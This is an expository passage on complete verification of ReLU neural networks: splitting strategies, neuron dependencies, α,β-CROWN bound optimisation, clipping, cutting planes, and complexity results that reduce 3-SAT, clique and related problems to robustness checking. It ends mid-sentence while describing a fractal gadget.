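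Halving each pixel's range once in a norm ball around an MNIST digit gives 2^784 boxes, a number with 237 digits. Botoeva and colleagues attribute the difficulty that input-splitting verifiers have with high-dimensional networks to this growth. Bunel and colleagues developed a rule for splitting on ReLU neurons and showed its advantages on convolutional networks with high-dimensional inputs. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) cite that work in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* when they call neuron splitting far more efficient than input splitting and restrict their own method to it.

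Splitting on neurons did better in those comparisons because the inputs were pixels. In a composite network the inputs are the transformation parameters, and there may be only one or two. Splitting on parameters is then attractive because a narrower range can stabilise many neurons at once and also tightens the relaxations of both the transformation and the network. In a rotation, pixel values follow curves as the angle changes, so fixing the state of every neuron would still leave the error from enclosing those curves. Splitting on neurons suits transformations that are linear in many parameters, or problems in which only a few neurons are unstable.

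Verifiers differ in what they split. According to the teams' own descriptions, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT splits the inputs for smaller networks and problems and the ReLU neurons for larger networks, while CORA splits both in the same search.

### Choosing a neuron that fixes others

In the one-pixel network, switching the first neuron off also switched off the second. A link like this between the states of two neurons is called a dependency. When splitting on one neuron also fixes others, the remaining subproblems have fewer unstable neurons and the worst case shrinks. Fixing ten additional neurons in a subproblem divides its worst-case count by 1,024.

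The patent application gives an example with two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0.5 and 2. One neuron in the first layer has the sum −2x1 + x2, which ranges from −1.5 to 4. Another has the sum −x1 − x2, which ranges from −3 to 0.5. Both are unstable, so there appear to be four combinations of states.

To look for a dependency, the verifier sets one sum to zero and computes the range of the other. Where −x1 − x2 = 0, the sum −2x1 + x2 equals 3x2 and lies between 1.5 and 3. Where −2x1 + x2 = 0, the sum −x1 − x2 equals −3x1 and lies between −3 and −0.75. Neither range contains zero, so the two lines along which the neurons switch do not cross inside the domain, and they divide it into three regions instead of four. Whenever −x1 − x2 is positive, −2x1 + x2 is positive too, so the second neuron cannot be on while the first is off.

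Dependencies also run between layers. A neuron that is off outputs zero, so it adds nothing to the sums in the next layer. If the remaining contributions keep one of those sums positive or negative throughout the domain, the neuron with that sum is fixed as well. In the patent application's network, switching off the neuron with the sum −2x1 + x2 switches off its neighbour. This in turn fixes one neuron in the second layer as on and another as off, so a single choice settles four neurons.

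Botoeva and colleagues point out that a dependency between two neurons rules out a quarter of all activation patterns, because it forbids one of the pair's four combinations of states. If twenty unstable neurons formed ten separate pairs with one dependency each, 3^10 = 59,049 of the 1,048,576 patterns would remain. Botoeva and colleagues look for dependencies while the MILP solver is running, rather than only once at the start, because dependencies are more common after the solver has fixed some of the neurons. They add each dependency to the program as a constraint.

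Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021), in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Dependency-Based Branching*, use dependencies to decide where to split. They report faster verification than with earlier complete methods, and their subproblems need fewer binary variables than the original problem. The patent application describes a rule of this kind. The verifier draws a graph whose points are statements such as "neuron 4 is off", with an arrow from one statement to another if the first forces the second. To score neuron 4, it counts the statements it can reach by following arrows from "neuron 4 is on" and adds the number it can reach from "neuron 4 is off". The total is the neuron's dependency degree, and the verifier splits on the neuron with the highest degree.

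A neuron's degree adds up how many other neurons each of its two states fixes, but it doesn't show how evenly they are divided between the states. Take a problem with twenty unstable neurons, and split it on a neuron of degree 6. If each state fixes three others, the two subproblems have at most 2^16 patterns each, or 131,072 together. If one state fixes six and the other none, the maximum is 2^13 + 2^19 = 532,480, about four times as many. This difference may not matter for a verifier that discards most cases early, so the degree is best used as a guide that takes little computation.

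The method in the patent application first runs an ordinary solver on the whole problem and monitors its progress, for instance by how fast it solves the relaxed linear programs. It computes dependencies and splits the problem only if progress is slow.

Counting fixed neurons makes sense for an MILP, where each unstable neuron requires a binary variable. For a verifier that relies on linear bounds, the value of a split depends on how much it tightens the bound on the output. The greatest vertical gap between the parallel lines around an unstable ReLU is −lu/(u − l). For a sum between −1 and 1 the gap is 0.5, but for a sum between −0.01 and 1 it is only about 0.01, so splitting on the second neuron would gain very little directly. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) also considers the indirect effect of a split: a tighter bound at one neuron narrows the ranges of the neurons after it,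 which tightens their lines too. The patent application includes a similar rule that gives the indirect effect a weight of two thirds, which worked well in its experiments.

In *Solution-Aware Vs Global ReLU Selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) use scores to select a very small number of important neurons. Only these get binary variables, and the rest stay relaxed. Their verifier solves many small MILPs of this kind instead of a few complicated branch-and-bound searches.

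### Optimised bounds and split constraints

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. The α in its name stands for the slopes of the lower lines. In the one-pixel network, changing the slope raised the bound from −0.7 to −0.1. A large network has a slope for every unstable neuron, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent, making repeated small changes that raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early can make the verifier miss a proof but cannot make it produce a false one.

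The β concerns the constraints that splitting adds. Take the case in which the first neuron is off, so that t ≤ 0 and h1 = 0. With the original upper line for h2, the margin is at least −0.1 − 0.4t. Minimising this formula over the whole domain gives −0.5 at t = 1, which is outside the case. The verifier could solve a linear program that includes t ≤ 0, but there is a cheaper way. For any β ≥ 0, the product βt is zero or negative throughout the case, so adding it to the lower bound keeps the bound valid:

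margin ≥ −0.1 − 0.4t + βt.

With β = 0.4, the bound is −0.1 for every t. The verifier can optimise β and the slopes together without a linear-program solver.

The bound was also −0.1 before the split. It reached 0.3 in the earlier calculation because that calculation also recomputed the second neuron's range. The line 0.4(t + 1) comes from the old range, in which the second neuron's sum can reach 0.8, but the sum cannot exceed −0.2 when t ≤ 0. With the old range, the case t ≥ 0 also has a bound of −0.1, and the verifier would have to split again on the second neuron.

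Zhou and colleagues report that existing implementations have this loss because they compute the ranges of the hidden neurons only once, at the start. Repeating the calculation for every subproblem would take too long. On a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, a full recalculation can take ten seconds per subproblem.

### Clipping away part of a subproblem

*Clip-and-Verify*, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, updates the ranges with less computation by keeping the linear formulas from the first pass and re-evaluating them on a smaller set of inputs. This takes 0.3 seconds for the network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons.

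One of the method's two versions, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box of possible inputs to the smallest box containing every input that satisfies the split constraints. In the one-pixel network, t ≤ 0 cuts the box from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0], where the second neuron is off, and the bound rises to 0.3. With more inputs, a constraint may rule out a corner of the box without narrowing the range of any single input. For example, if x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1 and a split adds x1 + x2 ≤ 0, each can still take every value in its range, so relaxed clipping changes nothing.

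Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to the range of each neuron. If a neuron's sum is x1 + x2 − 0.5, it ranges from −2.5 to 1.5 over the full box, but the constraint keeps it at or below −0.5, so the neuron is off. For one constraint, Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact new range can be found by maximising a function of a single number β, however many inputs there are. For several constraints, their algorithm adjusts one β at a time. Complete clipping takes more computation than shrinking the box once, and when there are too many unstable neurons, Zhou and colleagues apply it only to those with the highest scores.

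The bound on the output can also supply constraints. With α = 1, the margin of the one-pixel network is at least −0.1 + 0.6t, which is positive for every t above 1/6, so the verifier only has to search for counterexamples where t ≤ 1/6. In that range the second neuron is off and the margin is 0.3 + h1, which is at least 0.3, so the proof needs no split. Although α = 1 gave the worst minimum of the four slopes, its line proves part of the domain, which the line with the best minimum cannot do because it is negative everywhere.

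On the competition benchmark lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. However, having fewer subproblems does not always reduce the total running time. On the benchmark nn4sys, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 4.4 million to 2.1 million, but the total running time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds because each subproblem took longer.

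### Learning from discarded cases

A cutting plane is an additional linear inequality that every real solution satisfies but some false solutions of the relaxation violate. In the one-pixel network, h2 ≤ h1 always holds because t − 0.2 is less than t. The triangle relaxation treats the two neurons separately, so it omits this inequality and allows h1 = 0 together with h2 = 0.4. Adding h2 ≤ h1 removes that false solution and raises the bound from −0.1 to 0.3 without splitting. For a large network, it is hard to find the few useful inequalities among the vast number of valid ones.

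A verifier can derive new constraints from subproblems it has discarded. Suppose it fixes eight neurons and finds a positive bound, but two of those choices, neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, would have been enough. Then no counterexample can have that combination. This rules out one in four activation patterns, rather than the one in 256 ruled out by fixing all eight neurons. If δ3 and δ7 equal 1 when their neurons are on and 0 when they are off, the verifier can express the exclusion as δ3 ≤ δ7 and add this inequality, called a cutting plane, to the relaxation of every other subproblem. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), from the α,β-CROWN team, presents BICCOS, a method that derives cutting planes from conflicts of this kind.

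NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, stores such exclusions as logical statements, here "neuron 3 is off or neuron 7 is on". This technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, comes from programs that search for true-or-false assignments satisfying a logical formula. When a later subproblem switches neuron 3 on, the statement forces neuron 7 on without any new bound calculation. Exclusions that involve only a few neurons are the most useful because they apply in many parts of the search. One that involves all eight neurons would save almost nothing, because the verifier has already discarded the only subproblem it rules out.

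## Complexity theorems: the worst case for counterexample search

Splitting on neurons can produce 2^N subproblems. Dependencies, tighter bounds and cutting planes reduce that number on many problems, but they don't guarantee a reduction. Some other algorithm might avoid the exponential growth. Complexity theory can address this possibility because its theorems apply to every algorithm for a problem, including those that nobody has invented yet.

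### NP, coNP and completeness

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an object, such as whether a network has a counterexample in a given domain. An algorithm solves it in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length of the object's description. A network's description includes every digit of every weight. If the time grows as the square of the length, doubling the length quadruples the time, but if it grows as 2 to the power of the length, one extra digit is enough to double it.

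The class NP contains the decision problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. A standard example is 3-SAT, which concerns logical formulas such as

(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4).

Each bracket is a clause, and each of its three entries is a literal, meaning a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true or false to its variables makes every clause true. Such an assignment is the certificate. It is easy to check, but a formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments.

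Problems in coNP have certificates for their "no" answers. For example, "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because an assignment that satisfies the formula proves that the answer is no.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The definition of coNP-complete is the same with coNP in place of NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so translating it into another problem in polynomial time shows that the other problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists, but most researchers believe that none does (P ≠ NP).

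### The theorem and its scope

For ReLU networks with linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A network is robust when no counterexample exists, so deciding robustness is coNP-complete. Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in their 2017 paper introducing the verifier Reluplex. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired errors in both halves of the proof.

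Changes of brightness and contrast satisfy the theorem's conditions because the new pixel values are linear in the parameters. L∞ norm balls also satisfy them. Rotation does not, because the pixel values follow curves as the angle changes, so the proof that the problem is in NP doesn't cover it.

### Why the problem belongs to NP

The certificate is an activation pattern, with one bit for each ReLU neuron. Fixing every neuron as on or off makes all the constraints linear, so an algorithm can check the certificate in polynomial time by solving one linear program.

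Any solution of this linear program contains a counterexample. Conversely, running the network on a counterexample shows which neurons are on and which are off, and the linear program for that pattern has a solution. A verifier that splits on neurons solves the same kind of linear program, but without a certificate it may have to search 2^N patterns.

Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate. This seems more natural, since a single run of the network checks it. But the time for that run depends on how many digits the input has, and a real number can have infinitely many. The argument works only if every network with a counterexample also has one with few enough digits, which Katz and colleagues did not prove. Sälzer and Lange avoid the difficulty by using the activation pattern, whose length is the number of ReLU neurons. A short counterexample does always exist,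 because the linear program for the right pattern is solvable and has rational coefficients, and by a standard result every such program has a solution with polynomially many digits.

If a counterexample requires the rival class to score strictly higher than the original one, the proof needs an extra step, because linear programs do not allow strict inequalities. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) add a variable δ that measures by how much the strict inequalities hold, and maximise it. A counterexample with the given pattern exists exactly when the maximum is above zero. They prove that the problem with strict inequalities is also NP-complete.

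The membership proof implies that verification takes polynomial time if the number of unstable ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

### Turning a formula into a network

The hardness proof translates any 3-SAT formula into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network has one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Small groups of neurons, called gadgets, compute the formula's logical operations.

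The gadget for "not" computes 1 − q. For a clause with literals q1, q2 and q3, the gadget is

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. The sum of the gadgets' outputs is the number of true clauses.

Bollig works through the three-clause formula above. After replacing each "not X" with 1 − x, the clause gadgets are:

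- 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)
- 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1)
- 1 − ReLU(x2 − x3 − x4)

If X1 is true and the other variables are false, the input is (1, 0, 0, 0). All three ReLUs output 0, so the total is 3 and the formula is satisfied. If X3 is also true, the input is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the clause "not X1 or X2 or not X3" is false. The ReLU in the middle gadget then outputs 1, so the total is 2.

However, the inputs are real numbers, so they can also lie between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, every literal is 0.5 too. The three literals in each clause then add up to 1.5, so every clause gadget outputs 1. This happens even when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the network needs another gadget to exclude such inputs.

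Linear constraints on the inputs cannot exclude them, because any linear constraint that holds at both 0 and 1 also holds everywhere in between. Sälzer and Lange instead give each input x a gadget that computes

z = ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5.

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 0.5, so z is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The output constraints require every z to be 0 and the clause total to equal the number of clauses. An input meets these constraints exactly when it is a satisfying assignment for the formula. Constructing the network takes polynomial time, which completes the proof. The corresponding gadget in the paper by Katz and colleagues was meant to keep each input within a small distance ε of 0 or 1, but it accepted every input between 0 and 1.

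### The same formula as a robustness problem

These output constraints don't look much like a test of whether a classifier changes its decision. Sälzer and Lange come closer to such a test with a variant of the network, which they use to prove that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness. The variant's output is a single score: the sum of |x − 0.5| over all inputs x, minus the sum of ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) over all clauses. With n variables and m clauses, this takes 2n + m ReLU neurons. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the score can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

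This network becomes a classifier if the score above is used for class B and class A gets the constant score n/2 − 0.5. The original image has n grey pixels of value 0.5, and each pixel may change by up to 0.5. On this image, B scores 0, so the classifier chooses A. If the formula is satisfiable, some image in the norm ball gives B a score of n/2, and B wins by 0.5. For the three-clause formula, A always scores 1.5, and the image (1, 0, 0, 0) gives B a score of 2.

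If the formula is unsatisfiable, A wins everywhere in the ball by at least 0.5, provided that the three literals in each clause involve different variables (3-SAT is still NP-complete with this condition). If we round each pixel of any image in the ball to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, the rounded image must make some clause false. If rounding moves the three pixels in that clause by distances d1, d2 and d3, the clause's literals had exactly these values before rounding. B's score is therefore below n/2 by at least d1 + d2 + d3, because these pixels are not fully black or white, and by a further ReLU(1 − d1 − d2 − d3) for the clause. The two losses add up to at least 1, so B scores at most n/2 − 1.

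Deciding robustness in a norm ball is therefore coNP-complete even for a two-class network with one hidden layer. This argument does not depend on ties, since one class always wins by at least 0.5 at the point that decides the answer.

### How little structure hardness needs

The network above is shallow, and Sälzer and Lange also prove hardness when every ReLU neuron receives only one input with a non-zero weight. They drop the ReLUs from the clause gadgets and instead require the sum of the literals in each clause to be at least 1. The remaining ReLUs only force the inputs to 0 or 1, so these are enough to make the problem hard.

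The problem is also NP-hard when every weight and constant in the network must be zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number, whichever two numbers are chosen. The proof uses networks with eight layers. Two values, c and −c, are enough for hardness if the constraints may link several inputs or outputs. Many of these networks contain neurons that skip the ReLU step, and Sälzer and Lange asked whether the problem would still be NP-hard without them. Bollig shows that it would, by replacing each such neuron with two ReLUs, since s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).

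Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, start from a graph whose connections have positive or negative whole-number weights. It is NP-complete to decide whether the graph's points can be divided into two groups so that the connections between the groups have a positive total weight. Their network has one input per point. For each connection, it uses two ReLU neurons to add the weight times the distance between the two points' inputs.

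For example, suppose the weight is 3 between points 1 and 2 and −1 for each of the other two pairs in a graph of three points. The network computes

3|x1 − x2| − |x1 − x3| − |x2 − x3|.

Putting point 1 in a group of its own corresponds to the input (1, 0, 0), where the output is 2, the total weight of the connections between the two groups. For inputs whose entries are not all 0 or 1, the output is a sum of such totals, each multiplied by a number that is zero or positive, so the output can be positive only if some division of the points has a positive total.

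Halving all the inputs of this network halves its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese and colleagues use this to prove that checking whether one output stays below a limit is coNP-hard for any set of inputs that contains a ball, however small. They describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as previously open, although Sälzer and Lange's theorem already covers inputs between 0 and 1. The result of Froese and colleagues shows that the hardness does not depend on the shape or size of the input set. Shrinking a norm ball around an ordinary image tends to stabilise neurons, but shrinking one around the origin stabilises none in this network, because every neuron switches at the centre.

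### Approximating the worst case

In the worst case, estimating the smallest margin is as hard as computing it exactly. In the grey-image classifier, the smallest margin of A over B is −0.5 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 0.5 if it is not. An algorithm whose error was always below 0.5 would get the sign right and so solve 3-SAT. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 changes these values to −500 and at least 500, so even an algorithm with an error of up to 499 would get the sign right. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep its error below a fixed bound, however large, on all networks.

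Approximating the largest output to within a fixed factor is still NP-hard. The graph network outputs 0 at the origin, so its largest output over a ball is either 0 or positive, and deciding which is NP-hard. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the largest output would decide this, because it would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second. Froese and colleagues cite an earlier hardness result for approximation, by Weng and colleagues in 2018, for networks with one output and any number of layers.

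Interval arithmetic, linear bound propagation and the triangle relaxation all take polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, they and any other polynomial-time bounding method must therefore give very loose bounds on some networks. The bounds may still be tight on the networks that people want to verify.

### What the theorems imply for trained networks

If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network, although new splitting rules and tighter relaxations can make more problems manageable.

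NP-completeness alone does not imply that the worst-case time grows exponentially. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that Froese and colleagues use for a related problem, implies that the worst-case time for 3-SAT is exponential in the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, Sälzer and Lange's construction, combined with a standard result that limits how many clauses one has to consider, implies that the worst-case time for verification is exponential in the number of ReLU neurons. A better algorithm might be much faster, for example by replacing 2^N with 1.1^N, but its worst-case time would still grow exponentially.

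A counterexample is a short proof that a network is not robust, but no known kind of proof of robustness is always short. If robustness always had short proofs that a program could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. So in any format that can be checked in polynomial time, some robust networks probably have only very long proofs, and the large proof trees that verifiers produce are probably not just a fault of their format.

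These theorems concern the worst case across all networks as they grow, so they don't show that a particular trained network is hard to verify. The hard examples have weights chosen to encode a formula or a graph, whereas training chooses weights to fit data. Sälzer and Lange argue that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness, and that useful classes of networks with polynomial-time verification are therefore unlikely to exist. This inference is reasonable for classes defined by depth or weight values, but a hard class may also contain many easy networks. For example, a trained network with positive and negative weights belongs to a hard class, yet a verifier may prove it robust with the first bound it computes.

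3-SAT can be much easier in practice than in the worst case. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers on very large formulas from computer chip verification, but the same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas designed to be difficult. The SAT ReLU benchmark tests verifiers on networks built from logical formulas, but only experiments can show how close counterexample search on trained networks comes to its worst case.

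The theorems are also a poor match for many transformations. The 3-SAT construction needs an input for each variable that can be set to 0 or 1 independently of the others, and the graph construction needs one for each point. A norm ball around an MNIST digit has 784 such inputs, but a change of brightness and contrast has only two parameters, too few to set the pixels individually and encode a formula. These constructions therefore do not show that verification is hard for a transformation with one or two parameters, where whether it is hard depends on the depth of the network.

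## Complexity theorems: when the transformation has only a few parameters

The 3-SAT and graph constructions do not show whether verification is hard when the transformation has only a few parameters. A verifier could try to list all the linear regions of the composite network, which are sets of parameter values on which the network is a single linear function. The number of regions depends on both the number of parameters and the number of layers.

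### Counting linear regions

In a composite network whose only parameter is a brightness offset t, the sum computed by each neuron in the first hidden layer is linear in t, so each neuron switches between on and off at no more than one value of t. If that layer has n neurons, it has at most n switching points, which divide the range of t into at most n + 1 intervals. In the one-pixel network, the two neurons switch at t = 0 and t = 0.2, which gives three intervals, fewer than the four activation patterns two neurons could have.

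With two parameters, each neuron switches along a straight line in the parameter plane, so 100 neurons cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces. With d parameters, the number of pieces created by n neurons grows as n^d.

Within each piece, the first layer is linear, so the second hidden layer's sums are also linear in the parameters. Its n neurons therefore cut each piece into up to about n^d smaller ones, and every later hidden layer does the same. Complexity theorists usually count the output layer as well, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers. The number of linear regions is then O(n^((ℓ−1)d)), where the O means "up to a constant factor".

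For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, ℓ is 3 and the formula gives:

| Parameters | n^((ℓ−1)d) |
|---|---|
| d = 1, such as brightness | 10^4 |
| d = 3 | 10^12 |
| d = 784, the pixels of an MNIST digit | 10^3136 |

The last figure is far too high, because 200 neurons have only 2^200 activation patterns, or about 10^60. For this reason, Froese and colleagues, in their paper on injectivity, bound the number of regions of a single layer of m neurons by the smaller of 2^m and m^d. The figure for three parameters is also too high, since an exact count of the pieces in each layer gives at most 2.8 × 10^10.

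With only one parameter, there are far fewer regions than patterns. At most 101 × 101 = 10,201 of the 2^200 patterns hold over some interval of offsets. A verifier that splits on neurons one layer at a time, and discards every case that does not hold over an interval, would create at most about four million subproblems.

### Checking every region

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that lists the regions and checks each of them. For every region, it stores the inequalities that define the region and the linear formulas for the next layer's sums. It starts with the whole parameter space as one region and then processes the hidden layers in order:

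1. For each stored region, list the pieces into which the next layer's neurons cut the parameter space.
2. Intersect each piece with the region, and use a linear program to discard the intersection if it is empty or flat.
3. In each remaining piece, replace the outputs of the neurons that are off with zero and compute the formulas for the following layer.

After the last hidden layer, the margin is a linear function on every region. For each region and rival class, one linear program finds the minimum margin over the part of the region in the parameter domain. The network is robust if all these minima are positive.

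The one-pixel network with the doubled weight illustrates the result. Its margin is 0.3 for t ≤ 0, 0.3 + t from t = 0 to t = 0.2, and 0.7 − t from t = 0.2 to t = 1. The minima on the three intervals are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.3, so the network is not robust. With a single parameter, the linear programs are unnecessary, because a linear function on an interval has its minimum at an endpoint. The verifier only has to run the network at each switching point and at both ends of the domain.

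The total time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, which is polynomial if the numbers of layers and parameters are both fixed. A brightness check on a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons involves about a million intervals, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

### Fixed-parameter tractability

A polynomial time bound is less useful when its exponent contains d. Doubling n multiplies n^d by 8 when d = 3 and by 1,024 when d = 10. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a polynomial in n whose degree does not depend on d. f(d) may be very large, but it does not grow with the network.

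A ReLU layer is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs. Checking this by listing regions takes about m^d steps for a layer with m neurons and d-dimensional input. Froese and colleagues' paper on injectivity gives an algorithm that searches for a region where too few neurons are on for the layer to be injective. The search branches on at most d + 1 neurons at a time and goes at most d levels deep, so the factor m^d drops to (d + 1)^d. For 1,000 neurons and three-dimensional input, this factor drops from a billion to 64.

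Researchers asked in 2025 whether verification has a similar algorithm. The 2026 paper gives strong evidence that it does not, even for networks with one hidden layer. The evidence comes from the clique problem of finding k points in a graph that are all connected to one another. No known algorithm for this problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to k. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for it would yield one for the clique problem.

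W[1] is the lowest level of the W-hierarchy, a sequence of classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on that contain apparently harder and harder problems. The definition of level t uses logical circuits of limited depth in which each path passes through at most t gates with three or more inputs. A typical problem at that level is to decide whether such a circuit can output "true" when exactly k of its inputs are true.

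Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network with d inputs has a positive output anywhere is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to d, for every ℓ ≥ 2. Approximating the largest output to within any fixed factor is equally hard. The first result holds even when every bias is zero, so, like the earlier result for the graph network, it also applies to small boxes around the origin.

### A network that searches for a clique

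The proof for one hidden layer uses a version of the clique problem in which every point of the graph has one of k colours and the clique must contain one point of each colour. The network has one input per colour. Each point has a whole-number label, and no two pairs of labels have the same sum. For example, the labels could be 1 and 2 for the red points, 4 and 8 for the green points, and 13 and 21 for the blue points. The input (2, 8, 13) then selects one point of each colour.

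For each colour, the network computes a function that equals 1 when the input is a label of that colour and drops to 0 within a distance of 1/8. For each pair of colours, it computes a function of the sum of the two inputs. This function equals 1 when the sum matches that of two connected points' labels, and drops to 0 within a distance of 1/4. For example, if the points labelled 2 and 8 are connected, the function equals 1 at 10, and no other pair of labels adds up to 10.

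With three colours, there are three functions of one input and three functions of a sum. If the points 2, 8 and 13 form a clique, all six functions equal 1 and the total is 6. If the graph has no clique with one point of each colour, the total never exceeds 5. The network subtracts 5 from the total, so it has a positive output exactly when such a clique exists.

Each spike takes three ReLU neurons, so a larger graph requires a wider network but no more inputs, whereas the 3-SAT construction adds an input for every variable. For deeper networks, the proof replaces the clique with a logical formula, and the additional layers compute the formula's alternating "and" and "or" operations.

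The same construction limits how fast any algorithm can be. The exponential time hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes exponential time, implies that the exponent for finding a clique of size k must grow in proportion to k. Since the number of inputs, d, equals the number of colours, k, the exponent for verification must grow in proportion to d. Listing all the regions is therefore essentially the best method in the worst case.

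The qualifier "essentially" is needed because Froese and colleagues do not rule out a running time of n^(cd) for some constant c below 1. For example, a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons can have about 10^6 regions when there are three parameters, and an algorithm with c = 0.5 would search them in about 10^3 steps. They do rule out a general algorithm whose exponent grows only with the sum ℓ + d. With ten layers and ten parameters, ℓ + d is 20, while (ℓ − 1)d is 90.

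This theorem about networks also covers some transformations. Suppose an image consists of d patches and the transformation changes the brightness of each patch by its own offset. With suitable weights, the sum in each first-layer neuron can be any linear function of the d offsets, so every network with d inputs can appear as a composite network. Checking robustness to such changes is therefore as hard as the general problem with d inputs.

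Restricting the weights does not help much either, because in the networks with one hidden layer, each neuron already has only a few non-zero weights, all fairly small. Verification would be easier if a network had few regions that were simple to list, but according to the paper, it is unclear what natural assumption would guarantee this, or whether trained networks would satisfy it.

### One parameter and many layers

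With one parameter, the exponent (ℓ − 1)d is just the number of hidden layers. Ten hidden layers of 100 neurons allow up to about 10^20 regions, and a small network can already have a very large number. Two neurons can compute the function

2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5),

which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and every further application doubles the number of peaks. After 30 layers of two neurons each, the graph is a zigzag with more than a billion straight pieces.

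A network with many regions can still be easy to verify. This zigzag, for instance, always stays between 0 and 1, as one can see without listing its pieces. But Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with one input can produce a positive output is NP-hard if the number of layers may grow. Their construction encodes several choices in the digits of the single input. If a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, the input 472 sets variables 4, 7 and 2 to true. The network extracts one digit per hidden layer and then evaluates the formula. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of layers.

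These networks still become wider as the formula grows. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove that a fixed width is enough for NP-hardness. For networks with four neurons in every hidden layer, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input between 0 and 1 produces the output 0. With one neuron per layer, the problem takes polynomial time, because each layer can only preserve or reverse the function's direction, or flatten part of it. The whole function is therefore monotone, and with L hidden layers it has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces. Widths 2 and 3 were open in October 2026, although the researchers conjecture that width 2 is NP-hard.

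Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove NP-completeness at width 4 by a different method, in which the network simulates a general-purpose computer step by step. Their networks have four inputs, so this result doesn't settle the single-parameter case. They conclude that the difficulty of verification grows with depth and not with width.

### Storing many truth values in one number

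The proof for width 4 translates 3-SAT into a network with one input x, so x has to encode a truth value for every variable. A ReLU network cannot extract these values from the binary digits of x, because its output changes continuously with x and the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5.

Bournez and colleagues instead write x in base 4 and use only the digits 1 for true and 3 for false. If the first variable is true and the second is false, then

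x = 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

A number whose first digit is 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The network computes a continuous function that equals 1 up to x = 1/2, rises steadily between 1/2 and 3/4, and equals 3 from x = 3/4 onwards. Since no valid code lies between 1/2 and 3/4, this function gives the correct first digit of every valid code.

Subtracting the digit from 4x then moves the remaining digits forward. For x = 7/16, the first digit is 1 and 4x − 1 = 3/4, which is the code for the single digit 3. Repeating the operation extracts all n truth values.

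To check a clause, the network sets a flag and goes through the digits of x, clearing the flag if one of them makes the clause true. It moves each used digit to the end of x, which restores x to its original value before the next clause begins. It stores the flags as the digits of a second number, with 0 for a satisfied clause and 3 for an unsatisfied one. For example, if the clauses are "Y1 or not Y2" and "not Y1 or Y2", then x = 7/16 makes the first true and the second false, and the second number ends at 3/4. For x = 5/16, where both variables are true, it ends at 0.

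### The fractal gadget

So far, the network gives the right answer only if x is a valid code. A verifier has to consider every x between 0 and 1, including those in the gap, such as 0.6. At 0.6 the digit function returns 1.8, which is meaningless, and the later layers could produce a 0 even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

The fractal gadget is a small network that detects invalid inputs. In its ideal form, it applies this function F to x, n times in a row:

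- If the first base-4 digit of x is 1, F(x) = 4x − 1.
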